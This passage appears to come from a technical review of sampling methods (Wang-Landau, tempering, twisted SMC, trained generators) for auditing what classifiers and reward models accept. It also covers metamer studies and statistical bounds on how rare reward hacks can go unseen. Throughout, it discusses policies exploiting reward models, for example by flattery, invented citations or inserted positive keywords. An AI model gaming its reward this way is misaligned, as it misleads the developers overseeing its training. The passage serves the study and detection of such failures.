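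1. Propose a change from the current input x to x′.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), where S(x) is the value of S in the bin that contains x's score.
3. Add a fixed amount, log f, to S in the bin where the chain now is, and add 1 to H there. After a refusal, this is the old bin.
4. When H is roughly flat, reset it to zero, halve log f and continue with the same S.

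In an earlier version for digit classifiers, Liu and colleagues used 400 bins and considered H flat when the difference between its highest and lowest bin counts was less than the average count. The large early updates quickly move the chain away from common scores, and the small later ones refine the estimate.

Suppose 999,000 inputs have a low score and 1,000 have a high one, and each proposal picks one of them uniformly at random. At first the chain is almost always at the low score, so S grows there until it exceeds its value at the high score by log 999, or about 6.9. From then on, the sampler accepts every proposed move from low to high but only one in 999 from high to low. Because proposals land on low-scoring inputs 999 times as often, the two effects cancel and the chain spends equal time at the two scores.

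The resulting counts are relative, and scaling them to add up to the total number of inputs makes them absolute. If the reference distribution p isn't uniform, multiplying the acceptance ratio by p(x′)/p(x) makes S estimate the log-probability that an output drawn from p gets each score. One run then gives the distribution of scores under the tilted distribution at every β, because each score s has weight exp(S(s) + s/β).

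Random proposals also fail on a trained network, because changing one pixel of a noise image gives another noise image. Liu and colleagues ran the plain algorithm on a small classifier for 60 million steps, which took about ten days, and it covered only outputs from about −55 to −53. Their gradient version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds of flattening. The gradient version draws a smooth curve through S, backpropagates the curve's slope to the pixels, and uses Gibbs-with-Gradients to propose changes that lead towards outputs with low S.

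The gradient version has no proof of convergence, even though each of its two parts has one. It can also fail to reach part of the output range. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the first round covered outputs from about −220 to −33 and stopped at a sharp drop in the histogram. Real digits score above that drop, so the researchers knew inputs existed there and sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately.

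A flat histogram shows that the chain visited every score about equally often, but the chain may still have missed some kinds of input at each score. If a reward model gives 8 points both to flattery and to invented citations, a chain that samples only the flattery can still pass the flatness check.

### Running chains at several temperatures

Parallel tempering tackles the problem of stuck chains more directly. It runs several MCMC chains at once, each aimed at the tilted distribution for a different β. Chains with a large β mostly follow the reference distribution and move freely, while chains with a small β stay near high scores. From time to time the sampler proposes that two chains exchange their current inputs. If chain 1 holds x₁ and chain 2 holds x₂, it accepts the exchange with probability:

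min(1, exp[(1/β₁ − 1/β₂) · (r(x₂) − r(x₁))])

The reference probabilities cancel in the acceptance probability for an exchange. With β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1, the sampler always accepts an exchange that gives chain 1 the higher-scoring input. If the exchange would lower chain 1's score by two points, the sampler accepts it 14% of the time. A stuck chain can therefore move to a different region in a single step.

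A second step, histogram reweighting, combines the chains. Up to a constant, a chain at β visits each score s exp(s/β) times as often as the reference does, so dividing its histogram by exp(s/β) recovers the reference frequencies up to that constant. Each chain's estimates are reliable for the scores it visits often, and matching neighboring histograms where they overlap determines the constants.

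*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, applied this method to language models, with a sequence's likelihood as the score. The group sampled sequences of 25 and 100 tokens from GPT-2 and of 25 tokens from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The most likely sequences were mostly repeated words, so they restricted the analysis to a range of somewhat less likely ones. Sampling took most of the computing time. This study is the only one of these tests to use a method that counts inputs on pretrained language models, but its sequences were short and it did not include a reward model.

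Tempering works well when samples with intermediate scores lead up to the exploit. In the worked example, nothing scores between 2 and 8. The freest chain, which samples from the untrained policy, therefore has to find the exploit by chance before an exchange can pass it to the other chains.

### Writing many answers at once

Sequential Monte Carlo relies on language models generating text from left to right. It generates K answers in parallel, and at intervals drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones. If it only does this at the end, with the language model itself as the generator, it is the same as soft best-of-n. It improves on soft best-of-n by judging answers before they are finished.

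This requires a "twist" function ψ, which estimates what a partial answer is worth. The ideal twist is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it, and then repeat the following steps for each token:

1. Extend each partial answer by a token drawn from a proposal distribution q.
2. Give it the weight (p/q) · (ψ_new/ψ_old), where p and q are the probabilities of the new token under the reference model and the proposal. At the last token, the true exp(r(x)/β) replaces ψ_new.
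3. Draw K partial answers from the current K, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose that in the worked example, 1% of all answers open with "As a leading expert", including every exploit, so one in ten of these answers is an exploit. At β = 1, the ideal twist is about 305 after that phrase and 6.9 after any other opening. About ten of 1,000 partial answers start with the phrase. After one round of copying, about 308 do, and about 31 of those become exploits. Ordinary sampling of 1,000 answers would produce one exploit on average, and often none. The final weights correct for the copying, so the exploit's estimated share is still 30%.

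An inaccurate twist doesn't change the target. In the product of the weights along any answer, each ψ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and only exp(r(x)/β) remains. But a bad twist makes the weights very uneven, so the sampler needs more partial answers for the same precision. With a limited K, resampling can discard every partial answer that would have become an exploit. Because resampling repeatedly copies partial answers, many of the final answers may also share the same opening.

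The sampler can also use the twist to choose tokens, drawing each one with probability proportional to p·ψ. In the toxic-story task, Zhao and colleagues found that weighting finished stories from the plain model usually produced nothing above the threshold. Copying partial stories according to the learned twist gave nearly exact samples with enough stories, and using the twist to choose tokens did so with orders of magnitude fewer. Once the twist was used to choose tokens, copying partial stories made no further difference.

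Later work has mostly looked for twists that are better or take less compute. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) extends the approach to text that must satisfy a constraint. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) learns twists in advance for models that fill in text in no fixed order, because estimating them during sampling takes a lot of compute.

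*LatticeSMC* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) generates dance and music in chunks and uses the reward of the unfinished piece instead of a learned twist. It resamples only when the weights have become uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals K when all K weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. With 32 candidates, drawing in proportion to the weights raised a reward for repeated dance movements from 0.718 to 0.924, compared with 0.895 for the equivalent draw from 32 finished dances. A learned twist, which looks ahead, reached only 0.871, lower than both.

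It is unclear how well this shortcut would work for chatbots. Developers usually train reward models on complete answers, so the score for a partial answer may be meaningless. Scoring partial answers would also give no early sign of an exploit that depends on the last sentence.

### Training a generator

All the samplers so far pay the cost of the search again for each new batch. The alternative is to train a network to draw from the target distribution directly, after which a sample costs no more than an ordinary answer. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are one approach. They build an input piece by piece, and training aims to make each finished input appear in proportion to a chosen weight, here p(x)·exp(r(x)/β). For text written from left to right, a common loss for a generator q is:

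loss = (log Z + log q(x) − log p(x) − r(x)/β)²

Here log Z is a number learned along with the network. If the loss is zero for every x, q is exactly the tilted distribution. But the loss can be computed only for inputs that come up in training, so it can be close to zero even if an exploit never comes up.

The choice of loss also affects what a generator misses. Suppose the target distribution is half flattery and half invented citations, and the generator has learned only flattery. The KL divergence is only 0.69 nats when averaged over the generator's outputs, but infinite when averaged over the target's, because the generator gives half of them zero probability. Zhao and colleagues compared methods that minimize each version. On a variant of the toxic-story task, PPO, which minimizes the first version, scored 0.98 on the first and 1.32 on the second. Distributional policy gradient, which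 minimizes the second, scored 1.09 and 1.12.

Training a policy with a KL penalty also minimizes the first version, as the derivation of the tilted distribution showed. The trained policy can therefore converge on one exploit and miss another that the reward model scores just as highly, while a good sample would include both.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train such a generator alongside the policy, but they train it to produce answers that the reward model scores badly, so that training can make those answers rarer. They chose the second version of the divergence to cover as many kinds of bad answer as possible. They also weight each output by its target probability divided by its probability under the generator, which corrects the proportions for any kind of answer that the generator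 produces at least sometimes.

In limited tests, targeting a tilted distribution worked better than targeting all outputs beyond a threshold, perhaps because a threshold gives no training signal until some output crosses it. Exploration will probably be harder at larger scale and with starting models that rarely produce bad outputs. The largest experiment used a 1-billion-parameter policy and answers of up to 100 tokens.

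How much access someone has to the models rules out some samplers from the start:

| Sampler | Needs, besides scores | What it draws from |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | A generator | Accepted set, exactly |
| Soft best-of-n | A generator | Tilted distribution, approximately |
| Gibbs-with-Gradients | Gradients of the score and the reference log-probability | Any chosen target, after a long enough run |
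| Gradient Wang-Landau | Gradients of the score | All level sets in the chosen range |
| Parallel tempering | The same as the MCMC method it runs | Tilted distributions at several β |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities and a twist | Tilted distribution or accepted set, approximately |
| Trained generator | Reference probabilities and a training run | Tilted distribution, approximately |

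### Checking for missed regions

A low effective sample size is a warning that a few inputs dominate, but the value can be high just because the sampler hasn't found those inputs yet. Suppose 1,000 draws from the worked example contain 900 good answers, 100 bland ones and no exploit. At β = 1 the effective sample size is about 960. Replacing one good answer with the exploit lowers it to 11.

A more useful check for MCMC is to start several chains from very different inputs, such as random tokens, ordinary answers and answers already known to score highly. After a long run, the chains should agree on summaries like average length, average score and the share of answers in each language. If one chain's answers average 80 tokens and another's 200, and neither average changes much, the chains are exploring separate regions and neither samples those regions in the right proportions. Agreement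 between chains is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the chains may have missed the same region.

Planting a known input tests for one region in particular. The ratio of any two inputs' tilted probabilities doesn't involve Z:

π(a)/π(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

A tester who knows of one exploit can calculate how common it should be relative to an ordinary answer. With a trained generator, it takes seconds to compare that ratio with the ratio of the probabilities the generator assigns to the two answers. With MCMC, the tester can start a chain at the exploit and see whether chains started elsewhere reach it. If no exploit is known, the tester can make one by adding six points to the score of any answer that contains a chosen rare phrase, then check whether the sampler finds it.

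Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed a more formal version for sequential Monte Carlo. An ordinary run underestimates log Z on average. A second run, which includes one exact sample from the target and keeps at least one copy of it at every step, overestimates log Z on average. The average gap between the two estimates limits how far the sampler's output can be from the target. However, the included sample has to be a random draw from the target, and obtaining one may require the rejection sampling that the method is meant to replace. A single draw will also usually come from a common region, so the gap can look small by chance when the sampler has missed a rare region.

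The most convincing test of a sampler is to run it on a problem small enough for a computer to list every input. Liu and colleagues tested gradient Wang-Landau on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, of which there are about 34 million, and the sampled histogram matched the full count almost exactly. They tested parallel tempering by comparing two small language models on strings of eight digits, of which there are 100 million. The ratios between four kinds of agreement and disagreement were 1 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75 by sampling and 1 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73 by enumeration. Plain MCMC at a single temperature gave a different distribution of scores, as expected without reweighting.

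Zhao and colleagues (2025) limited a small language model to two-token answers and calculated the exact total probability of a bad answer. They used this probability to check the trained policy, not the generator. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it quickly and then stalled, while training on the generator's outputs kept reducing it. Average reward was almost the same for both methods.

A sampler that works on a small problem can still fail on a large one. Liu and colleagues confirmed that plain Wang-Landau worked on a 16-by-16 magnet model, then ran the same code on their digit classifier, where it spent ten days between −55 and −53.

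## What has sampling shown about classifiers?

Most of this work has used image classifiers, because a person can usually see at a glance whether an image matches its label. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. A few groups returned to the subject in 2025. The experiments differ mainly in how strongly they restrict the search to realistic images.

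### Confident mistakes on realistic images

The simplest example, in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020), uses pictures of a triangle on top of a rectangle. Three numbers define each picture: the rectangle's width, the rectangle's height and the triangle's height. A short triangle on a wide rectangle looks like a house, and a tall triangle on a narrow rectangle looks like a rocket. The researchers trained a classifier that told the two apart with 97.3% accuracy, then looked for pictures that it rated exactly 50% likely to be a house. With the three numbers as coordinates, these pictures form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so a randomly drawn point has no chance of landing on it.

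MCMC fails here too. Every point off the surface has probability zero, so the chain has no indication of which way to move. Bayes-TrEx, the method that Booth and colleagues went on to develop, avoids this by giving near misses some weight:

weight of z = p(z) · exp(−(f(g(z)) − c)² / (2σ²))

Here z is a short list of numbers that the generator g turns into an image, and p(z) is how likely the generator is to draw that list. f is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, and c is the target confidence. The researchers set σ to 0.05, so an image that misses the target by 5 percentage points keeps 61% of its weight, and one that misses by 20 points keeps 0.03%.

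The chain moves through values of z instead of changing pixels. For handwritten digits, z had five numbers, while each image had 784 pixels. Nearly every value of z gives something like a digit, so the chain doesn't have to cross regions of random noise. For CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with cubes, cylinders and spheres, z described the objects in the scene. The renderer has no gradients, so the chain made random changes to the scene. Drawing 500 samples took about half an hour on one graphics card, at 3.75 seconds per sample.

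The researchers then barred the renderer from drawing spheres and searched for scenes that the classifier labeled with high confidence as containing exactly one sphere. One scene had only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained a sphere. A saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect an output, highlighted a small red cylinder. Removing the cylinder lowered the confidence to 0.1%, which is good evidence that the cylinder caused the mistake.

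On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, sampling showed that the classifier tends to label chunky shoes as bags. The test set would not have revealed this, because the classifier never labeled an ankle boot in it as a bag.

The test sets generally contained few confident mistakes. The classifier confidently disagreed with the labels of 84 of the 10,000 handwritten test digits, but 60 of those labels were wrong. Of four kinds of error, the 15,000 CLEVR test images contained no examples of one, scenes wrongly classified as containing two cylinders, and at most 15 of each of the others. Booth and colleagues count their search for such two-cylinder errors as a success, but it succeeded only partly, because the classifier's average confidence in the sampled scenes was 54.5% and the target was 100%.

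Sampling can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers. In one study, researchers trained a network on photographs of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, where it was right 61% of the time. A second network, which had also trained on unlabeled handwritten digits, was right 71% of the time. They then sampled digits that each network classified with near certainty and labeled them by hand. The first network was right on 80% of its confident samples, and the second on 71%. Anyone who planned to act only on confident classifications should therefore have preferred the first network, despite its lower overall accuracy.

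The results depend on the generator, however. With a variational autoencoder, the researchers found digits that the classifier split evenly between two classes for 38 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 10 pairs in the test set. Some of these digits were not ambiguous to a person, such as an obvious 7 that the classifier split between 3 and 7. The same search failed with a generative adversarial network, which makes sharper images. The researchers concluded that the classifier is confident about nearly all sharp images. To check, they trained another classifier to be unsure, and the search then succeeded.

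### Sampling every possible image

Liu and colleagues gave every possible image the same weight and used no generator. Their small classifier for handwritten zeros and ones outputs a single number, positive for a one and negative for a zero, and gets 97.8% of test images right.

The researchers divided the range of scores into groups five points wide and drew 200 images from each, with 50,000 pixel changes between draws to avoid near copies. They found no recognizable digits in the groups with strongly positive or strongly negative scores.

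Real test digits score between about −20 and 12, while most possible images score around −55. The network therefore classifies almost all noise as a zero, more confidently than it does real zeros. A larger network, ResNet-18, classified every test image correctly, yet its samples looked much like the smaller network's. Its run had not converged, so the researchers avoid firm conclusions about it.

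This is not very surprising, because the network can only output "zero" or "one", its training data contained no noise, and it has to give noise some score. The sampled images also had more black in the background as the score rose, which is more useful to someone debugging the classifier. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network relies heavily on the background to tell ones from zeros. A developer could test this by darkening the background of real digits.

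The counts are less reliable than the images. There is no proof that the sampler converges, and the published estimate for the highest scores can't be right. According to the paper, images that score −20 are e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those at the most common score, and images that score 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. But there are only 256⁷⁸⁴ images of this size, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, so the second figure implies far less than one image with a score of 18, and the sampler found some. The general shape of the distribution may still be right, since the count falls steadily as the score rises.

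### Changing the content and keeping the score

Unrecognizable images are not the only problem. Two images can both be perfectly clear, show different things, and still get identical scores.

Every good classifier has to ignore some differences. A cat is still a cat when it turns its head, so the score for "cat" should not change. Researchers call this invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that classifiers also ignore differences that matter. Write F for the classifier's scores and o for the label that an ideal judge would give. Their definition of an "invariance-based adversarial example" is an image x* made from an image x such that:

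F(x*) = F(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

The more familiar kind of adversarial example is the opposite case, where a change that the judge would ignore alters the classifier's answer.

To produce such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. An ordinary network throws information away at each step. This one outputs as many numbers as it takes in. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the 1,000 classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. That allows a simple swap:

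1. Run image A through the network and keep its 1,000 class scores.
2. Run image B through the network and keep the ignored numbers.
3. Put the two parts together and run the network backwards.

The resulting image looks like B but gets exactly the class scores of A. The researchers could combine almost any content with any set of scores in this way. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to two standard networks of the time, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). ResNet-152, a larger standard network, can't run backwards, so the researchers adjusted images by gradient descent until the scores approximately matched, and they found the same failure.

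The experiment shows that images in the same level set can deserve different labels. This does not follow from the size of the level sets alone. They must be enormous, because 1,000 scores cannot determine an image made of some 150,000 numbers, but each could have consisted entirely of images that deserve the same label, such as the same cat in different poses and lighting.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which falls as a network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once a few features are enough to predict the labels in the training data, using others barely lowers the loss. They tested this by adding a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that indicated the correct label. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the extra pixel.

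They also proposed a remedy in which a second classifier is trained to identify the digit from the numbers that the first one ignores. The first is penalized whenever the second succeeds, which discourages it from leaving useful information in those numbers. For the reversible network, this cut the error on images without the extra pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a second version of the test, where the background texture revealed the digit during training but was random afterwards, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The digits were still readable, so the network was still relying far too much on texture.

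### What people see in model metamers

Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately combined the scores of one image with the content of another. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested images that were not designed to mislead. They made each image, called a model metamer, by adjusting random noise over 24,000 steps of gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph in a chosen layer of the network.

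If two images match in one layer, they also match in every later layer, including the output. A metamer is therefore in the same level set as the original photograph, apart from small errors in the match. The researchers kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph much better than randomly paired images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

People saw metamers of 400 photographs for 0.3 seconds each and picked one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They easily recognized metamers from the early layers of five standard image networks, but did worse with each later stage and were close to guessing at the last ones. The networks themselves classified the metamers about as well as the original photographs. The same thing happened with two networks that recognize spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like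 noise to people.

The researchers then tried a range of changes to the image networks:

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| More training data | Still fell in late layers |
| Training without labels | Still near chance in the last layers |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training with random perturbations | Little or no benefit |
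| Training with adversarial perturbations | Clearly better, but still below natural images |
| Filtering to reduce aliasing (false patterns from downsampling) | Much better in middle layers, little change in the last |

Adversarial training, in which developers perturb training images to cause mistakes and teach the network the correct labels, was the most effective change. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based adversarial examples than undefended ones. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of changes. A network that has learned to ignore every change below a certain size will also ignore small changes that alter the correct answer, whereas metamers can differ from the original by any amount. Even among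 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and how recognizable the metamers were.

When people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding with metamers that match a photograph in several networks at once. Metamers of single networks, including a vision transformer, were again unrecognizable in late layers. When four convolutional networks were combined, other networks recognized an average of 41.9% of the late-layer metamers, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. Ensembles of ordinary transformers showed no such improvement.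 The study did not measure recognition by human participants, though Feather and colleagues had found that recognition by people and by other networks agrees closely.

If this carries over to reward models, an answer that several independently trained reward models score highly is more likely to deserve its score than one that a single model scores highly. The size of this advantage would depend on how different the reward models are, since models trained on the same comparisons may have learned the same mistakes.

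### How the search method affects the result

Researchers can also explore what a network ignores without matching activations. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image but still strongly activate the same output, such as the one for "cup". They used an image generator and an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. They could measure the difference either in pixels or in a chosen layer of the network.

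The choice of layer strongly affected the results. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer mostly changed texture and color, and maximizing it in a deep layer mostly changed viewpoint or the number of objects. A good classifier should ignore most of these deep-layer changes.

Twenty-five people then tried to identify the resulting images. As the researchers maximized the difference in deeper layers, recognition got worse for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and better for the standard version, although it stayed higher for the adversarially trained version throughout. Metamers had not shown this pattern. Tausani and colleagues explain that a metamer stays as close as possible to the original in the chosen layer, while their method moves as far away as it can. The two methods therefore explore different parts of the set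 of images that the network treats alike.

"Alike" is also a loose description here. In the main test, on the adversarially trained network, the target output was on average 34% lower than for the starting image. Many of these images would fall outside a narrow band of scores, so the experiment is better evidence of which changes a network tolerates than of which inputs score exactly the same.

The generator also affects the results. It learned from natural images, so its output tends to look natural even when the network would respond equally to static. Feather and colleagues deliberately left out any preference for natural-looking images. When they added a preference for smooth images as a check, people recognized more of the metamers, although the network had not changed. They also point out that their optimization may not sample uniformly from all of a network's metamers. Their results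 therefore show that a great many unrecognizable metamers exist, but not what share of the level set they make up.

### Would larger models do better?

All of these experiments found inputs with similar scores but very different content, but the networks were small. Liu and colleagues' digit classifier had two main convolutional layers. The vision transformer that Tausani and colleagues tested had 86.6 million parameters. The smallest reward models in common use have about four times as many parameters as that transformer, and the largest have about 800 times as many. None of the experiments used a text classifier.

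Some evidence suggests that scale alone would not solve the problem. Feather and colleagues included five networks with larger training sets, and people's recognition of these networks' metamers still declined in late layers. Across 26 image networks, those that performed best on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognizable metamers. But these networks all date from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in size.

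The argument about the training loss doesn't depend on model size. The Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models is a form of cross-entropy applied to pairs of answers. If the longer answer is nearly always the preferred one in the training data, a reward model can get a low loss by measuring length, and also checking facts would lower the loss only slightly. Larger models can learn more features, but the loss favors only those that improve their predictions. The reward models for mathematics whose scores barely changed when Xu and colleagues deleted the question may be an example of this.

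Better data would help more directly. If the training set contains many pairs in which the longer answer is wrong and people rejected it, length no longer predicts the preference and the model has to use something else. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, which have already learned a lot about what text means, whereas most of the image classifiers learned only from labeled pictures. This probably makes the crudest failures rarer, but the final score may still not use what the model has learned, because the last layer reduces everything to a single number.

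## How much can a set of samples prove?

The classifier experiments produced many wrongly accepted inputs, but these examples alone don't show how common such inputs are. Estimating that also requires labeling the samples and weighting each by how many inputs it represents. Even then, a few hundred labeled samples can easily miss a failure that training would find.

### From labels to an estimate

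Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, introduced a method called OmniInput. It has four steps:

1. Sample inputs from every bin of scores, and estimate how many possible inputs each bin contains.
2. Ask people to label the samples, from 0 for an input that clearly doesn't belong in the class to 1 for one that clearly does.
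3. Average the labels in each bin to get that bin's precision.
4. Choose a threshold and average the precisions of all accepted bins, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

If r(z) is the precision of the bin at score z and ρ(z) is the number of inputs in it, the last step is:

precision = Σ r(z) · ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over the accepted bins

Suppose the accepted set has two bins, one with 1,000 inputs and a precision of 0.1, the other with 10 inputs and a precision of 0.9. The first contains 100 good inputs and the second contains 9, so the overall precision is 109/1,010, or 10.8%. Someone who labeled the same number of samples from each bin and averaged the results without weighting them by bin size would get 50%.

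Recall is the share of all good inputs that the model accepts. Calculating it would mean dividing the 109 good inputs by the number of good inputs in the whole space. Nobody knows that total, but it is the same at every threshold, so OmniInput can still show how recall changes with the threshold.

Real bins often differ in size by many orders of magnitude. The precision is then almost exactly that of the largest accepted bin, which is usually the one just above the threshold. Labels from the other bins hardly affect the estimate. Liu and colleagues labeled 30 inputs per bin in their language-model experiments. If about half of the inputs in the largest bin are good, 30 labels leave a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

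To predict what training will produce, a developer can keep the labels and multiply each bin's weight by exp(z/β), provided that the original weights come from the untrained policy's outputs. This works because tilting doesn't change the mix of inputs at a given score. If the small bin in the example scores five points higher than the large one, reweighting at β = 1 raises the precision from 10.8% to 58%. With a reward hack, reweighting would lower the precision, because the highest-scoring bins would have the lowest precision.

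### What OmniInput found

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They used the same 100 million eight-digit strings as for Model-diff, and trained a small language model to write those whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. The sampled estimates of bin size and precision were very close to the true values. This is good evidence that the arithmetic and the sampler work, but not that the labeling does, since a computer can check the rule without human judgment.

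Liu and colleagues then applied the method to a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The classifier was right on 91% of its usual test sentences. One ten-token sample that it scored as strongly positive read "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". Longer samples also had a few words like "positive" and "dazzling" among dozens of unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier mostly responds to positive keywords and not to grammar or sentence structure.

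The 91% and the word lists are compatible because they come from different reference distributions. Nearly every possible string of tokens is a word list, so low precision on such strings is weak evidence about precision on film reviews. The reliance on keywords is more worrying, because a policy could add a few of these words to otherwise fluent text. A developer could test for this by inserting the keywords into negative reviews.

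For GPT-2 and Llama models, the score was the average loss per token, so a low loss means that the model assigns the text a high probability. For GPT-2, precision was high on 25-token texts but low on 100-token texts. The older Llama model did better than Llama 2, which is a little surprising. As in Model-diff, the researchers left out the most likely texts. That makes sense for comparing readable text, but anyone looking for reward hacks would want to start with the most extreme scores.

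### Comparing what two models accept

A developer who retrains a reward model to fix a flaw will want to know what else changed. Model-diff, which Liu and colleagues built to compare two language models, may offer a way to find out. It samples inputs that model A accepts and scores them with model B, then does the reverse.

Neither sample shows how many inputs its model accepts. Model-diff can still estimate the ratio between the two totals by using the inputs that both models accept, since their number is the same whichever model the sampling starts from. Suppose model A accepts 500 inputs and model B accepts 200, including 100 that A also accepts. A sample of 50 from A will contain about 10 shared inputs, and a sample of 50 from B will contain about 25. Dividing each sample size by its number of shared inputs gives 5 and 2, which matches the true ratio of 500 to 200.

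The differences between real models were large. GPT-2 medium gave a higher loss than GPT-2 small to at least 98% of the 25-token texts sampled from GPT-2 small, and the same was true with the models swapped. For 100-token texts, the medium model had about 30 times as many inputs in the chosen range as the small one. But when the researchers added slight noise to the weights of a copy of GPT-2 small, the original gave a lower loss than the copy to almost all the inputs, including those sampled from the copy.

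The developer would have to choose a threshold for each reward model, since their scores have no common zero. The estimate is also unreliable when the overlap is small. If only 3 of 300 samples are shared, chance alone can easily make the ratio wrong by half.

### What 300 labels can rule out

Suppose a developer labels 300 independent samples and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. That equals 5% when f is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, a common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of samples. With three failures in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

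A bound of 1% sounds reassuring, but a training run draws far more samples than any audit:

| Failure rate | Chance that 300 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected number in 60,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 | 6 |

A hack with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will probably not appear among 300 samples, and labeling 30,000 samples at a minute each would take 500 hours. In training, the policy will produce the hack about six times in 60,000 rollouts (single answers or episodes), even if its frequency never changes. In practice, each success makes the hack more common, and *SimHack* tries to predict when it will take over.

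The 1% bound also assumes 300 independent draws from one distribution. If an MCMC run yields 30 different answers and ten near-copies of each, the sample is equivalent to about 30 draws and the bound rises to 9.5%. Spreading the labels over bins has a similar effect. With 300 labels split evenly over 15 bins, each bin gets 20. If one bin contains nearly all accepted inputs, finding no failures only bounds the failure rate at about 14%.

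### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Samples that contain failures may still miss important kinds of failure. The standard tool for assessing this is the Good-Turing estimator. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose people sort 300 wrongly accepted answers into kinds, such as flattery or invented citations, and 30 of the answers are each the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next wrongly accepted answer will be of a new kind is 30/300, or 10%.

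We can see why this works by taking one answer out of the sample and treating it as the next draw. That answer is a new kind only if no other answer in the sample is of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 300 answers. If we do this for each answer in turn, we get a new kind 10% of the time.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good-Turing estimator's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n. For 300 samples, that is a typical error of up to 4.5 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much weaker guarantee, that the estimate is within 30 points of the truth with 95% confidence at this sample size. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less bias, but Good-Turing's bias is at most 1/n, or a third of a point here, which is a small part of the error.

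The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Someone who splits flattery into praise for the question, praise for the user and false agreement will find more kinds that occur once, and so will estimate a higher chance of new ones. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies a version based on similarity, which estimates the probability that the next draw will resemble something seen a given number of times, such as once. Letting the groups overlap doesn't make the worst-case error grow any faster. However, the proof requires a definition of similarity fixed in advance, so it wouldn't cover a reader who makes up the categories while reading the samples. The method also doesn't estimate how much lies outside all the groups.

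Software testers use the same idea when they have found no failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares automated testing to ecologists' surveys of insect species. Each test input is an individual, and its behavior, such as the path it takes through the program, is its species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the first error would be a new species, so the chance of an error on the next test is at most the chance of a new species. Böhme tested such estimators on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of testing. The estimators worked reasonably well even though the testing tool chose new inputs partly based on earlier ones, which violates the assumption of independent draws.

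For a reward model, the main limitation is that the estimate covers the total probability of all unseen kinds, not how bad any of them is. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses that estimating this total differs from bounding the probability of a particular unseen event. An unseen kind with a probability of 1 in 10,000 hardly changes the total, but it could have the highest reward.

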